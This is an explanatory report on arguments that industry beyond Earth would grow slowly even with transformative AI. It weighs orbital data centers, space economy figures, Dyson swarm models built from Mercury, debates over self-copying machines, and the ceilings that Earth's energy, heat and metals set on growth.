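# Arguments that space expansion would stay slow even with transformative AI

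## What the claim says

Space expansion is the spread of people, machines and industry beyond Earth. It now consists of satellites, a few astronauts, and a few robots on other worlds, and people who study advanced AI disagree about how long it will stay that limited. Some expect AI to move heavy industry off Earth within a few decades, or much sooner. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research group that measures AI progress, quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks superhuman AI agents will probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or something comparable "a year or two" after they take over the work of invention. Others who expect fast expansion anticipate Dyson swarms, which are very large numbers of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

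Proponents of the slow view expect nearly all economic value to come from Earth for a long time. People who think AI will disappoint would also expect little from space, but the more interesting version of the view accepts that AI will transform the economy. It holds that industry will still stay on Earth because the planet is large, has plenty of resources, and already has the customers.

Neither side has much engineering analysis to support its view. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it did its own research, but complains that almost nobody has worked out how hard the resulting technologies would be to build.

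### Terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* explains that the phrase comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which adopted it in 2016. The term defines AI by its effects, whereas AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the ability to do nearly all the cognitive work people do. *Transformative AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, draws the same distinction. But METR, an AI evaluation group, notes that some people define AGI by economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in world output. In this report, AGI always refers to ability.

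AI could remake law, medicine and software, and so count as transformative, without speeding up construction. In an industrial explosion, physical output also accelerates rapidly, because AI and robots can build more robots, factories and power plants without human labor. The essay *The industrial explosion* describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and the robot factories copy themselves about once a year. Finally, very small machines build things to order. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, similarly estimates from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

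Such forecasts are easiest to compare by doubling time, the time something takes to become twice as large. World output grew 3.4% in 2025, according to the European Space Agency (ESA) *Report on the Space Economy 2026*, and at that rate it doubles in about 21 years. Epoch AI mentions a common argument that advanced AI could push growth above 30% a year, and at 30% output doubles in about two years and eight months. Binder's figure is about one year. It is easy to believe that space stays small if output doubles every 21 years, but the slow view also has to hold at the two faster rates.

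Off-world industry means mines, factories, power plants or computers operating outside Earth's atmosphere. It includes a data center in orbit but not a rocket factory in Texas or a phone's navigation app, although the last two are usually included in "space economy" statistics.

### What "slow" could mean

People who say that space expansion would be slow may have any of three things in mind:

- Small presence: few people or machines live or operate off Earth.
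- Small share: off-world industry makes only a small part of world output.
- Late independence: a long time passes before off-world industry can grow without supplies from Earth.

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio links, allowed SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centers, which are satellites that carry AI chips and run on their own solar power. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the deadlines as one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If SpaceX only just met these deadlines, it would launch 500,000 satellites in the last two years, or 250,000 a year. For comparison, ESA counts 4,556 spacecraft of all kinds launched in 2025. SpaceX may well never build the full number. In *The Space Economy at a Glance 2026* (2026),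 the OECD counts more than two million satellites in filings and announced plans, and expects companies to deploy only a fraction of them.

If all one million machines were launched, the number in orbit would grow more than fiftyfold without adding any people.

A million computing satellites would be one of the largest industries in the world but only about 1% of today's world output, by a very crude estimate. ESA reports that military spending of $2.9 trillion was 2.5% of world output in 2025, so world output was about $116 trillion. SpaceX's connectivity business, which is mainly its Starlink internet service, took in $11.4 billion that year and had roughly 9,300 satellites in orbit at the end of it, or about $1.2 million per satellite. If each computing satellite earned the same, a million would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year. The estimate is crude because a computing satellite is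 a much bigger machine than a Starlink and nobody knows what price a million of them could command. Their share of energy use would be similar. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives a peak power of up to 250 kilowatts per satellite, so a million would have up to 250 gigawatts, a little over 1% of the roughly 20 terawatts (trillion watts) that humanity uses.

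The satellite industry has no independence from Earth. Factories on Earth make every satellite, and rockets launch it from the ground. When a satellite wears out, it falls back into the atmosphere and its replacement must also be launched from Earth. If launches stopped, the whole industry would be gone within one satellite lifetime.

A seed, meaning a first set of machines that builds more machines from local material, could also become independent while still tiny. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year would take eight years to outweigh everything now in orbit, which is about 18,000 tonnes according to Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*. It would hardly register in any economic figure until then, but would be very hard to ignore afterwards. This is why writers concerned with the long run care most about independence. *Space governance*, a problem profile from the careers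 nonprofit 80,000 Hours, expects a Mars base to need a continual supply of parts, fuel and people at first. It calls the point of self-sufficiency critical because from roughly then on the settlement could help humanity recover from a catastrophe on Earth. It also compares a gradual spread over a century or longer with an "explosive" one by probes that copy themselves. In the explosive version, independence comes first and everything else follows quickly.

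Off-world industry's share of world output also depends on how much Earth's economy grows. Suppose off-world industry makes one thousandth of world output and keeps that share while the economy doubles ten times, which would take ten years with annual doublings. The economy would then be about a thousand times larger, and off-world industry alone would produce about as much as the whole world does today. A prediction that the share would stay small would be right, but it would be badly wrong to conclude from it that there would be little industry in space.

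### The argument in steps

The case for slow expansion usually arrives as a bundle of considerations. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Earth has room for decades of further growth.
2. While that room lasts, a dollar or a robot earns more on Earth than in space.
3. Space has little to sell to people on Earth.
4. Law and caution slow whatever space projects remain attractive.
5. So value creation stays overwhelmingly on Earth.

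The conclusion is about share. It does not cover how many machines are in orbit or when they could operate without Earth, and the premises are more useful for one of those questions than the other.

The premise that Earth has room for decades of growth supports little beyond the claim that only a small share of activity would move to space. It removes a reason to leave but doesn't stop those who want to go. The premise also weakens if AI speeds up growth, because Earth's energy use has a ceiling, set ultimately by how much waste heat the planet can shed, and faster growth reaches it sooner. Room for a tenfold expansion would last about 69 years at the 2025 growth rate, nine years at 30% a year, and a little over three years if output doubled annually.

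The claim about returns supports both a small share and late independence. Investors expect a project to beat a hurdle rate, the return the same money could earn elsewhere. Besides its launch cost, a seed on the Moon would need years of funding before it produced anything to sell. But the claim applies only to investors who want a return, and space has always attracted other funders too. Governments spent €119 billion on space in 2025 by ESA's count, more than half of it on defense, while private investment in space ventures came to €11.7 billion. Even the private figure includes about $1 billion that ESA assumes Jeff Bezos put into his own rocket company, Blue Origin. Higher returns on Earth would not obviously stop any of this spending, so the premise does little to show that presence stays small.

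The shortage of things to sell is a reason to expect a small off-world share, and also late independence as long as a base in space has to import. A base that needs machine parts from Earth must earn the money for them or find a patron. Once it can make everything it needs, it can grow without customers on Earth, so the shortage is no reason to expect an independent off-world industry to stay small.

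Arguments from law and caution support expecting delays in both presence and independence. They are a poor guide to share, because a ten-year wait for permits changes when an industry starts but may not change how big it gets. Rules also restrict industry on Earth. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* mentions that American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centers in the November 2026 midterm elections. Such restrictions make orbit look better by comparison.

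Some of the premises matter more than others. If the last one failed and every permit were granted overnight, the other three could still support the conclusion. But if Earth ran out of room, the first premise would fail, and so would the second, because returns on Earth would drop. Faster growth strengthens the second premise by raising the return that a space project has to beat, but it weakens the first by bringing Earth's limits closer. Most of the dispute is about which effect is larger, and for how long.

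### How much happens in space now

ESA counts 2,730 tonnes launched in 2025, up 31% on the year before, with Starlink satellites making up 70% of the total. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* gives about 2,700 tonnes, and Jonathan's Space Pages gives 3,194 tonnes. A large ore carrier can load more than fifty times any of these totals at one port call.

The number of working satellites is growing much faster than the world economy. Jonathan's Space Pages listed 17,316 active satellites on 26 November 2026, of which 11,177 were Starlinks. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Active satellite population "rises 29% in last year to nearly 17,000"*, the total rose 29% in a year. On the 30% forecast, the entire economy would grow at about that rate after advanced AI, so satellite growth would have to speed up considerably to outpace the rest of the economy.

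Estimates of space revenue depend on what they include. The Space Foundation's *The State of the Global Space Economy* (2026) estimates $686 billion for 2025, or about 0.6% of world output. The OECD gives $550–600 billion, or about 0.5%. The Satellite Industry Association's *Affordability and Productivity Drive Historic Satellite Industry Growth* (2026) has the narrowest count, at $429 billion, or a little under 0.4%.

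Companies earn most commercial space revenue on Earth. Space Foundation attributes 70.9% of it to products and services on Earth that rely on satellites, such as navigation apps, fleet tracking and satellite television. ESA splits the market into €75 billion for building and launching spacecraft and €489 billion for everything downstream. Most of the €75 billion also pays for work in factories on Earth.

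Off-world industry's exact share of world output today is hard to determine, but a generous upper guess is about 0.09%, or $105 billion. That is the Satellite Industry Association's figure for satellite services (television, broadband, images of Earth), and it includes plenty of ground staff and marketing. Activities closer to what the fast camp has in mind, such as manufacturing in orbit and work on the Moon, are smaller still, though Space Foundation reports that the two sectors covering them grew by 23% and 43%.

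The slow view is about where production happens, and by that measure space starts from something like a thousandth of output. Revenue may understate what space contributes. The OECD estimates that satellite-enabled services support around 18% of British output, and a long failure of navigation signals would certainly cost far more than anyone pays for them. But output that depends on satellites isn't necessarily produced in space, just as nearly all output depends on electricity but most of it isn't produced by power stations.

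## The case for rapid industry beyond Earth

People who expect industry to move into space quickly mostly agree that it will grow on Earth first, but they think Earth will fill up soon. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, describes this sequence in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Today a new factory needs new workers, so building factories faster than the population grows adds less and less output. Once AI can control robots well enough, that limit disappears. In the industrial explosion that follows, the whole stock of machines can double at a regular pace until it runs short of something no factory makes, such as land, ore or a way to get rid of heat.

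Shulman estimates how fast industry could grow from how soon each kind of machine pays for itself. An H100, one of the main AI chips of 2024, cost about $30,000 and by his estimate did roughly as much computation as a human brain. A skilled worker on $100 an hour earns that in 300 hours, so software that did the same work on the chip around the clock could pay for a second chip in under two weeks. An industrial robot costs $50,000 to $100,000, and with good enough software it could replace several factory workers and pay for itself in well under a year. Some solar panels in sunny deserts already return the energy that went into them in about eight months. Shulman expects another tenfold improvement, after a much larger one since the 1950s, to cut the doubling time for energy to about one month. As proof that physics allows such fast growth, he cites living things such as duckweed, a small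 floating plant that can double in a couple of days.

The trouble with this method is that a factory's payback time can be much shorter than its construction time. A chip factory might earn back its cost in a month and still take years to build, and an economy that needs chips, robots and power stations can't keep doubling faster than the slowest of the three. Shulman partly allows for this. TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had about $100 billion of plant and equipment in 2022 against $70 billion of revenue, so it would have to charge far more to recover the cost of its plant within a year. He thinks buyers would pay, because the chips would still be cheap next to the labor they replaced, but this doesn't account for the years needed to build a factory.

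Industry on Earth could not keep doubling for long. About 200,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, and Shulman thinks harvesting 5% or 10% of that is close to the most the planet can sustain. Ten percent would be about a thousand times the energy humanity uses now, or ten doublings. Those would take ten months at one doubling a month, a decade at Binder's estimate of one a year, and about two centuries at the 2025 growth rate. Nuclear power would not raise the limit much, because the waste heat from enough reactors would eventually boil the oceans. The rest of the solar system has about two billion times Earth's solar energy and capacity for shedding heat.

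Shulman expects computing to be a natural candidate for moving off Earth, because its product is information and it needn't be near its customers. He also mentions a reason that could apply before Earth is full: a very rich society might prefer to keep the oceans free of floating solar farms and pay to put energy-hungry industry in space. But in his account, industry would leave mainly because Earth gets crowded. He can accept that Earth has room and offers better returns, but on his numbers both stop being true within months or years. At the time of the interview, he thought it more likely than not that this kind of growth would clearly begin within 20 years.

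### Research first, then machines

Shulman's machines are mostly better versions of existing ones. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, also expects new kinds, and her "year or two" is an estimate of how soon they would arrive. She told 80,000 Hours that by the early 2030s AI would probably beat the best human experts at every task they can do from a computer. Those systems could have people build robots for them, and within a year, or perhaps a couple of years, they could be running the chip factories, repairing the equipment and gathering the raw materials. She sees a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

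In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the process into three milestones. AI is adequate in a sector once it can make any progress there without people. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow the sector more than losing the people would, and supremacy when people only get in the way. She expects AI to pass all three in AI research first, which might take about five years in total. It would then pass them in AI production, meaning the chips, factories and power plants that AI runs on. She thinks the second round would mainly require spreading AI widely and manufacturing enough robots, since the AIs from the first would learn physical skills from very little data. By the end, people would have nothing to contribute to any physical goal with a measurable result, such as sending something to space or terraforming a planet.

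Most economists expect nothing like this. Cotra thinks the two camps disagree because they trust different stretches of history. Skeptics look at the past 150 years, when growth in the richest countries stayed near 2% a year despite the arrival of electricity, television and computers. The other camp looks at the past 10,000 years, when growth sped up from perhaps 0.1% a year because larger populations had more ideas and better ideas made it possible to feed more people. If AIs and robots can do everything needed to make more AIs and robots, that loop could start again. She grants that bottlenecks would keep growth below some theoretical peak of 1,000% a year, but she has not heard of one that would hold it at 2%, or even 10%.

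Her argument is more convincing on whether growth could speed up a great deal than on when any particular machine would be built. *The future will be weirder than that* makes the simplest argument for a date. It argues that 500 years of ordinary progress would surely be enough to develop self-copying probes, so superhuman AI working a hundred times faster could develop them in about five. This holds only if development time depends on research speed alone. Thinking a hundred times faster doesn't make a furnace heat up or a spacecraft arrive a hundred times sooner, and nobody knows whether 500 years is the right starting figure.

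### Dismantling Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argued in *Eternity in six hours* that, if self-copying probes could be built, humanity could eventually send them to every galaxy within reach. Civilizations in millions of other galaxies, had they existed, could already have reached ours in the same way, which they argued sharpens the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens. The launches would use about six hours of the Sun's entire output, which they proposed collecting with a Dyson swarm built from Mercury.

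Mercury is close to the Sun and about 70% metal, mainly iron. The swarm would consist largely of thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square meter, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimeter thick. Armstrong and Sandberg call this ample, since the reflecting film could be about five hundred times thinner if a network of struts supported it.

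In this proposal, work begins with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Sunlight there carries about 9 kilowatts per square meter, so the panels produce 3 gigawatts, assuming that a third of it ends up as useful power. A tenth of that goes to machines that throw material off the planet, such as electromagnetic launchers. Each kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape, so the launchers can throw 33 kilograms a second, or about a million tonnes a year. Half of this material is usable, so a year's mining supplies enough for about 130 square kilometers of new collectors, which beam their power back to Mercury and speed up the mining. But it takes five years to turn each load of rock into a working collector in the right orbit.

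The power supply doesn't grow for the first five years. After ten, the collectors supply around 2 terawatts, a tenth of what humanity uses, and during the eleventh year they pass humanity's total consumption. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days. The last load of material would need another five years of processing, so completing the swarm would take about 36 years.

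They find that most of Mercury's mass leaves in the last four years. Growing from one square kilometer to a complete swarm in 36 years takes about 55 doublings, or one every eight months or so, which puts about six doublings in the last four years. When those four years begin, the launchers have only about a sixty-fourth of their final power, and a percent or two of the planet has gone. At year 27, the industry would already be huge, but Mercury would be nearly intact.

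The number of collectors doubles in much less than the five-year build time. Each collector supplies material for well over a hundred more every year, so each batch is hundreds of times larger than the one before. If doubling took five years, 55 doublings would take 275 years. The build time still slows the project more than anything else does. With a build time of one year and everything else unchanged, the same loop produces a finished swarm in roughly a decade.

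### How the answer depends on doubling time

Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, started from this model and expects a full Dyson swarm to take between 20 and 60 years to build. He thinks construction could begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives. Stone rebuilt the model and tested versions that used asteroids instead of Mercury, moved the swarm closer to the Sun, accounted for refining, or changed the time it takes to make a collector. He describes the range as a subjective opinion. Others cannot check his work because he has not published it, partly out of worry about advertising how easy such a project might be.

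His reasons also conflict. He thinks that people are unlikely to dismantle Mercury at all, and that refining and infrastructure would add time. But he also thinks five years is far too long for robots built after AGI, and suggests that days or weeks might be enough to turn asteroid rock into a collector. Such fast building is hard to reconcile with a floor of 20 years. If building took only a month, the loop described above would finish in about two years, so something else must set the floor. Stone suggests a shortage of some rare ingredient, perhaps a material for onboard computers or the argon that many ion thrusters expel.

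A seed with a mass of a million tonnes would have to double about 47 times to use half of Mercury. A seed of 500 tonnes, the heaviest that Armstrong and Sandberg consider, would need about 58 doublings.

| Doubling time | From a million-tonne seed | From a 500-tonne seed |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 4 years | 5 years |
| Eight months | 31 years | 39 years |
| One year | 47 years | 58 years |
| Five years | 235 years | 290 years |

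The size of the seed makes little difference to how long the project takes. A million tonnes is more than 350 times the mass that all the world's rockets launched in 2025, so the smaller seed is far more realistic to send, and it adds only 11 doublings. Even a 30-gram seed would need only about 82 in total. The doubling time matters much more, since lengthening it from one month to one year turns a project of a few years into one of half a century.

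The right row depends on how fast machines off Earth could copy themselves. Even under the deliberate AI slowdown that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) discuss, the economy doubles roughly every year, in line with Binder's estimate. If machines off Earth copied themselves at that rate, Stone's upper limit of 60 years would look about right. Shulman's doubling time of one month gives an answer well below Stone's lower limit. But there is no particular reason for industry off Earth to grow at the same rate as the economy on Earth. It could grow faster because sunlight at Mercury is more than six times as strong as at Earth, and collectors orbiting the Sun would receive it constantly. It could grow more slowly because a seed would have no suppliers, roads or repair shops, and would have to build its own version of each before it could grow at full speed.

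### What the Mercury plan leaves out

Stone is only partly right that Armstrong and Sandberg ignore refining. They set aside nine-tenths of the available power to cover waste, breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing material. That comes to about 80 megajoules for every kilogram that leaves the planet, several times the energy needed to make a kilogram of steel on Earth. The allowance is generous for iron mirrors but might not be for solar cells or chips, which need much purer material.

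More seriously, the calculation does not account for the diggers, smelters, launchers and collector factories, which in the last four years would have to move between two and three trillion tonnes of rock every second. Including them would lengthen the schedule less than one might expect. If every tonne of collectors needed ten tonnes of such equipment, which took the same five years to make, the doubling time would rise from about eight months to a little over a year, and the total from 36 years to about 60. Armstrong and Sandberg remark that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works, and for errors of this sort they are broadly right.

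They mention worries about how to cool the core as the planet comes apart, but their timetable makes no allowance for it. Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Even if the robots did all the refining in orbit, and the launchers lost as heat only a tenth of the energy they put into the rock, Mercury would still have to radiate away 1.8 × 10²⁹ joules. With its surface at 1,000 kelvin, that would take more than a thousand years. Doing it in four years would push the surface above 4,000 kelvin, and iron melts at about 1,800. Radiators could help, but they would have to multiply the planet's radiating area dozens of times to finish the job within a few decades.

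This limit is a strong objection to dismantling a whole planet in 31 years, but a much weaker one to rapid industrial growth off Earth, because it hardly affects the early stages. On the same assumptions, a thousandth of Mercury could be removed in about two years, and a thousandth of the swarm would supply about six billion times as much power as humanity uses now. Reaching that point takes 45 of the 55 doublings. Asteroids, which Stone thinks are the most plausible source of material, would avoid most of the problem because they have almost no gravity and a lot of surface for their mass.

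Scarce elements are harder to judge because the amounts needed depend so much on design. Iron mirrors use what Mercury has in bulk, although Armstrong and Sandberg note that the surface has less iron than the core, so the first collectors might need other materials. Stone's worry applies to computers and thrusters. If an ingredient made up a millionth of each collector's mass, finding enough for the first thousand collectors would be easy, but turning half of Mercury's mass into collectors would take 165 trillion tonnes of it. Designers could substitute something more common, perhaps quickly with AI doing the design, but each substitution adds engineering work that the timetable takes for granted.

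### Can a seed make all its own parts?

A seed can grow at its own pace only if it can make every part of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg take their upper limit of 500 tonnes from a self-copying probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, describing every stage of copying. The probe would run on fusion power, need only basic AI, and take 500 years to copy itself, largely because it would gather fuel so slowly. At that rate, 58 doublings would take 29,000 years, so the design offers no support for fast growth. It is still evidence that an engineer can work through the steps of self-copying using cautious assumptions. NASA also had a design for a self-copying factory on the Moon in 1980, and Armstrong and Sandberg expect future generations to do better.

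For their main calculation they assume a replicator of just 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They reason from nature, where an acorn of about a gram grows into a solar-powered factory for more acorns. But an acorn grows in soil, with water and air, and is the product of a very long evolution. They admit that nobody knows how to build the smallest designs, which are the size of molecules. The heavier of their two replicators weighs about 17 million times as much as the lighter one, which gives some idea of how uncertain the right size is.

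A seed could import some of its parts and still grow quickly for a while. Suppose a Moon base made 95% of its mass from local material and imported the other 5% from Earth. If all 2,730 tonnes that rockets launched in 2025 had been parts for the base, and had somehow reached the Moon, the base could have added about 55,000 tonnes that year. With 99.9% local production, it could have added 2.7 million. Chips are very light for what they do, so a seed could import them for a long time before making its own. But ten more doublings would multiply the imports it needs by a thousand, whatever share of its mass they make up. Rocket fleets might keep up while Earth's economy was doubling just as fast. Once Earth reached its limits, the imports would stop growing, and so would the off-world industry unless it could make the remaining parts itself.

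In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics for the publication Understanding AI, debate whether and when AIs on Earth could manage without people. Such a population of AIs would have its own mines, power plants, chip factories and robots, and could keep growing if every human died. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) had called this plausible within five to ten years, and in the debate Cotra says it is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

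Lee's pessimism comes from watching robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He can't say exactly why, though he suspects that reliability, repairs and thin margins all played a part. A humanoid robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out isn't worth buying, however clever it is. Even starting from a good prototype, he would expect it to take 10 to 20 years before there were hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots.

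He also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because there is money in it, and that a generally capable AI could recover the rest by reading, doing the job badly and improving. She also thinks that today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, in which case better AI would fix many of the problems Lee raises. The profit argument seems the stronger of her first two for chips, because factories can't meet demand, but it is weaker for the thousands of dull upstream products for which nobody has much reason to train a specialist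 AI.

For space, the most important part of the debate is Lee's description of how automation is likely to proceed. He expects machines to take over 95 to 99% of most jobs, with people doing the rest, such as unloading a truck or climbing a telephone pole. That would still permit enormous growth on Earth, where a factory can hire people for the remaining work, but there is nobody to hire on an asteroid. An operator on Earth could control a robot on the Moon with a round-trip delay of under three seconds, but the delay for Mercury is ten minutes or more, and in either case the robot would still need good enough hands. If Lee is right, Earth's economy could take off decades before a seed could run without human help, and space expansion would stay slow through at least the early part of the boom.

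A seed has some advantages over the whole economy that Cotra and Lee have in mind. It needn't make the newest chips, its designers can pick whatever is easiest to copy, and AIs on Earth can do much of the thinking it requires. These advantages could make self-sufficiency off Earth possible sooner than Lee's dates suggest, although each simplification is likely to reduce efficiency somewhat and so lengthen the doubling time.

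### The missing engineering estimates

In the July 2026 Epoch AI essay, JS Denain and Anson Ho object to the assumption that capable AI would quickly lead to finished machines. They argue that expecting near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two requires believing that a shortage of skilled workers is the main obstacle to building them now. They don't claim that this is false, but they say people rarely check it, and they reject the usual shortcuts. Economic growth is a poor guide, because someone who knew only that AI had raised world output a hundredfold couldn't tell whether humans had reached the stars. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which shows that physical things can double that fast but is weak evidence about robots. This last point weakens Shulman's argument from duckweed more than his argument from payback times.

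Denain and Ho would like some researchers to choose a technology, define it concretely, make explicit assumptions about the AI, and then estimate how long the work would take or what resources it would need. The assumptions might cover the number of AI workers, their speed, and the robots they control. Denain and Ho can think of only one public example, Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could double within weeks.

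Denain and Ho argue that a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do is useful even if nobody can predict what it would do, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, people who still expect it soon have to say which further ability would make the difference. This would help a good deal with seeds, since much of the argument between Cotra and Lee is about whether the obstacle is thinking, manual work or time.

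Denain and Ho also defend the older practice of exploratory engineering, working out from known physics what future engineers could build. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could propel a rocket fast enough to escape Earth's gravity, while gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide relay of three satellites about 19 years before one existed. Denain and Ho admit that they picked these cases to make their point and that a list of every failed attempt might look far worse. Even Tsiolkovsky's correct calculation did not show when rockets would reach space, and the argument over space expansion is largely about dates.

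Armstrong and Sandberg consider it easy to show that a machine is compatible with known physics, but far harder to estimate when, or whether, anyone could build it. They assume only that AI and self-copying machines will become available at some point in the next few millennia. Their 31 years start when a fully automated mine and its first square kilometer of panels are already running on Mercury. They see no fundamental technological barrier to a major government setting up a small, ordinary mining operation there, although it would be expensive and probably nobody will try. Cotra's forecast would compress the remaining work into a few years, but Denain and Ho could not point to any study of a self-copying seed comparable to Binder's study of solar power.

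## How much growth Earth's energy and materials allow

It is easier to calculate when the economy would run out of room to grow on Earth than how fast a seed could copy itself on Mercury, because scientists have already measured most of the relevant quantities. The slow view depends on Earth having room for decades of growth. How much energy and material the planet can supply partly determines whether it does, but how fast the economy uses them matters much more.

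### Sunlight, land and heat

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates that covering all of Earth's land with solar panels would supply about 6 petawatts, which by his figures is more than 300 times the 18 terawatts humanity uses now. At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square meter over day and night. He assumes panels that convert a quarter of it and then lose a fifth of their output to dust, heat and wiring. That leaves 40 watts per square meter, which he multiplies by Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometers of land.

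Shulman's limit of 5 to 10% of the sunlight reaching the atmosphere is 10 to 20 petawatts. He told 80,000 Hours that this would give each person about a million watts, compared with a few thousand today. If machines became as efficient as living things, a million watts could run 50,000 AIs at the 20 watts a human brain uses, or 10,000 robots at the 100 watts a human body uses.

With Binder's panels, generating 20 petawatts would require covering Earth's entire surface, including the oceans. Shulman expects panels to reach 40 or 50% efficiency, but even those would need an area nearly equal to all the land to supply 10 petawatts. He estimates that all the plants on Earth capture only about 100 terawatts.

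Heat could limit Earth's energy use to a lower level than area does. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Spread over Earth's surface of 510 million square kilometers, one petawatt of heat from nuclear or fossil fuel adds about 2 watts per square meter, compared with about 0.04 from today's energy use. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would add about 4 watts per square meter, which climate scientists expect would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, so one petawatt of extra heat might eventually cause about 1.5°C of warming. Nuclear plants turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so a petawatt of nuclear electricity would add about 6 watts per square meter and cause three times as much warming.

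Solar panels use sunlight that would reach Earth anyway, so they add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Bright desert sand reflects a third or more of the light that hits it, and a panel reflects perhaps a tenth. A panel on sand would therefore absorb about 50 watts more per square meter than bare sand and deliver 40 watts of electricity. The extra heat is less than half of what a nuclear plant gives off for the same electricity, but it is not negligible. A panel floating on dark seawater would add almost no heat.

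Panels covering all the land, however, would absorb an extra 4 or 5 petawatts on these rough numbers, because land on average reflects roughly a quarter of the light. That is about 9 watts per square meter of the planet, which would cause more warming than two doublings of carbon dioxide. People could compensate by reflecting sunlight away elsewhere, but that would take up area too. Six petawatts is therefore a generous ceiling for any civilization that wants to keep its climate.

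### How long the room would last

Energy use would have to double about 8.4 times to grow from 18 terawatts to 6 petawatts. The table shows how long energy use would take to reach four levels: 100 terawatts, 1 petawatt, Binder's figure for all land, and the top of Shulman's range.

| Growth in energy use | 100 terawatts | 1 petawatt | 6 petawatts | 20 petawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 58 years | 136 years | 197 years | 237 years |
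| 10% a year | 18 years | 42 years | 61 years | 74 years |
| 30% a year | 7 years | 15 years | 22 years | 27 years |
| Doubling every two years | 5 years | 12 years | 17 years | 20 years |
| Doubling every year | 2.5 years | 6 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Doubling every month | 2.5 months | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |

Earth has room for two decades of growth only if energy use rises by less than about a third each year, and for three decades only if it rises by less than about 21%. Ordinary growth rates are well below these limits, while annual doubling is far above them. At 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, Earth has room for about 22 years of growth, and only if people cover all the land.

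People would not cover all of Earth's land with solar panels, because much of it is farm, forest, city or ice, and they would object to losing most of it. Panels on a tenth of the land, more than one and a half times the area of the Sahara, would supply 600 terawatts. Energy use would reach that level in about 13 years at 30% annual growth, or in five years if it doubled every year.

The height of the ceiling matters much less when growth is fast. If the ceiling were ten times lower, growth would reach it 78 years sooner at 3% a year, but only about three years sooner with annual doubling. Whether to count the oceans, or how much desert people would give up, can therefore change the answer by a lifetime in a slow economy but by only a few years in a fast one. The starting point is also a little uncertain, because the 18 terawatts include fuel energy that engines and power stations waste as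 heat. An all-electric version of today's economy would need less, so the ceilings might be one doubling further away.

Output can also grow faster than energy use, as it has for decades. Shulman expects machines to do millions of times more thinking while energy grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Better drugs, designs and software might then make people much richer without using much more land. If output grew by 30% a year and energy use by 15%, covering the land would take about 42 years instead of 22.

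If AI mostly improves information, the economy could grow with little extra energy, which supports the slow view. The argument is much weaker for an industrial explosion, because making steel, machines and power stations takes energy. Binder notes that the best iron and aluminum plants already use about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, and that this has barely changed in decades. Even a tenfold economy-wide improvement in energy efficiency would allow just over three more years of growth if the economy doubled every year.

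### Metals

Binder also calculated the quantities of materials his solar power system would need and compared them with known deposits. Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably now, and resources also include deposits they might be able to mine later. All figures are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts | Needed for 1 petawatt | Needed for 6 petawatts | Reserves | Resources |
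|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 or less | none listed |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | 90,000 or more |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | none listed |
| Nickel | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 350 or more |
| Copper | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 260,000 or more |

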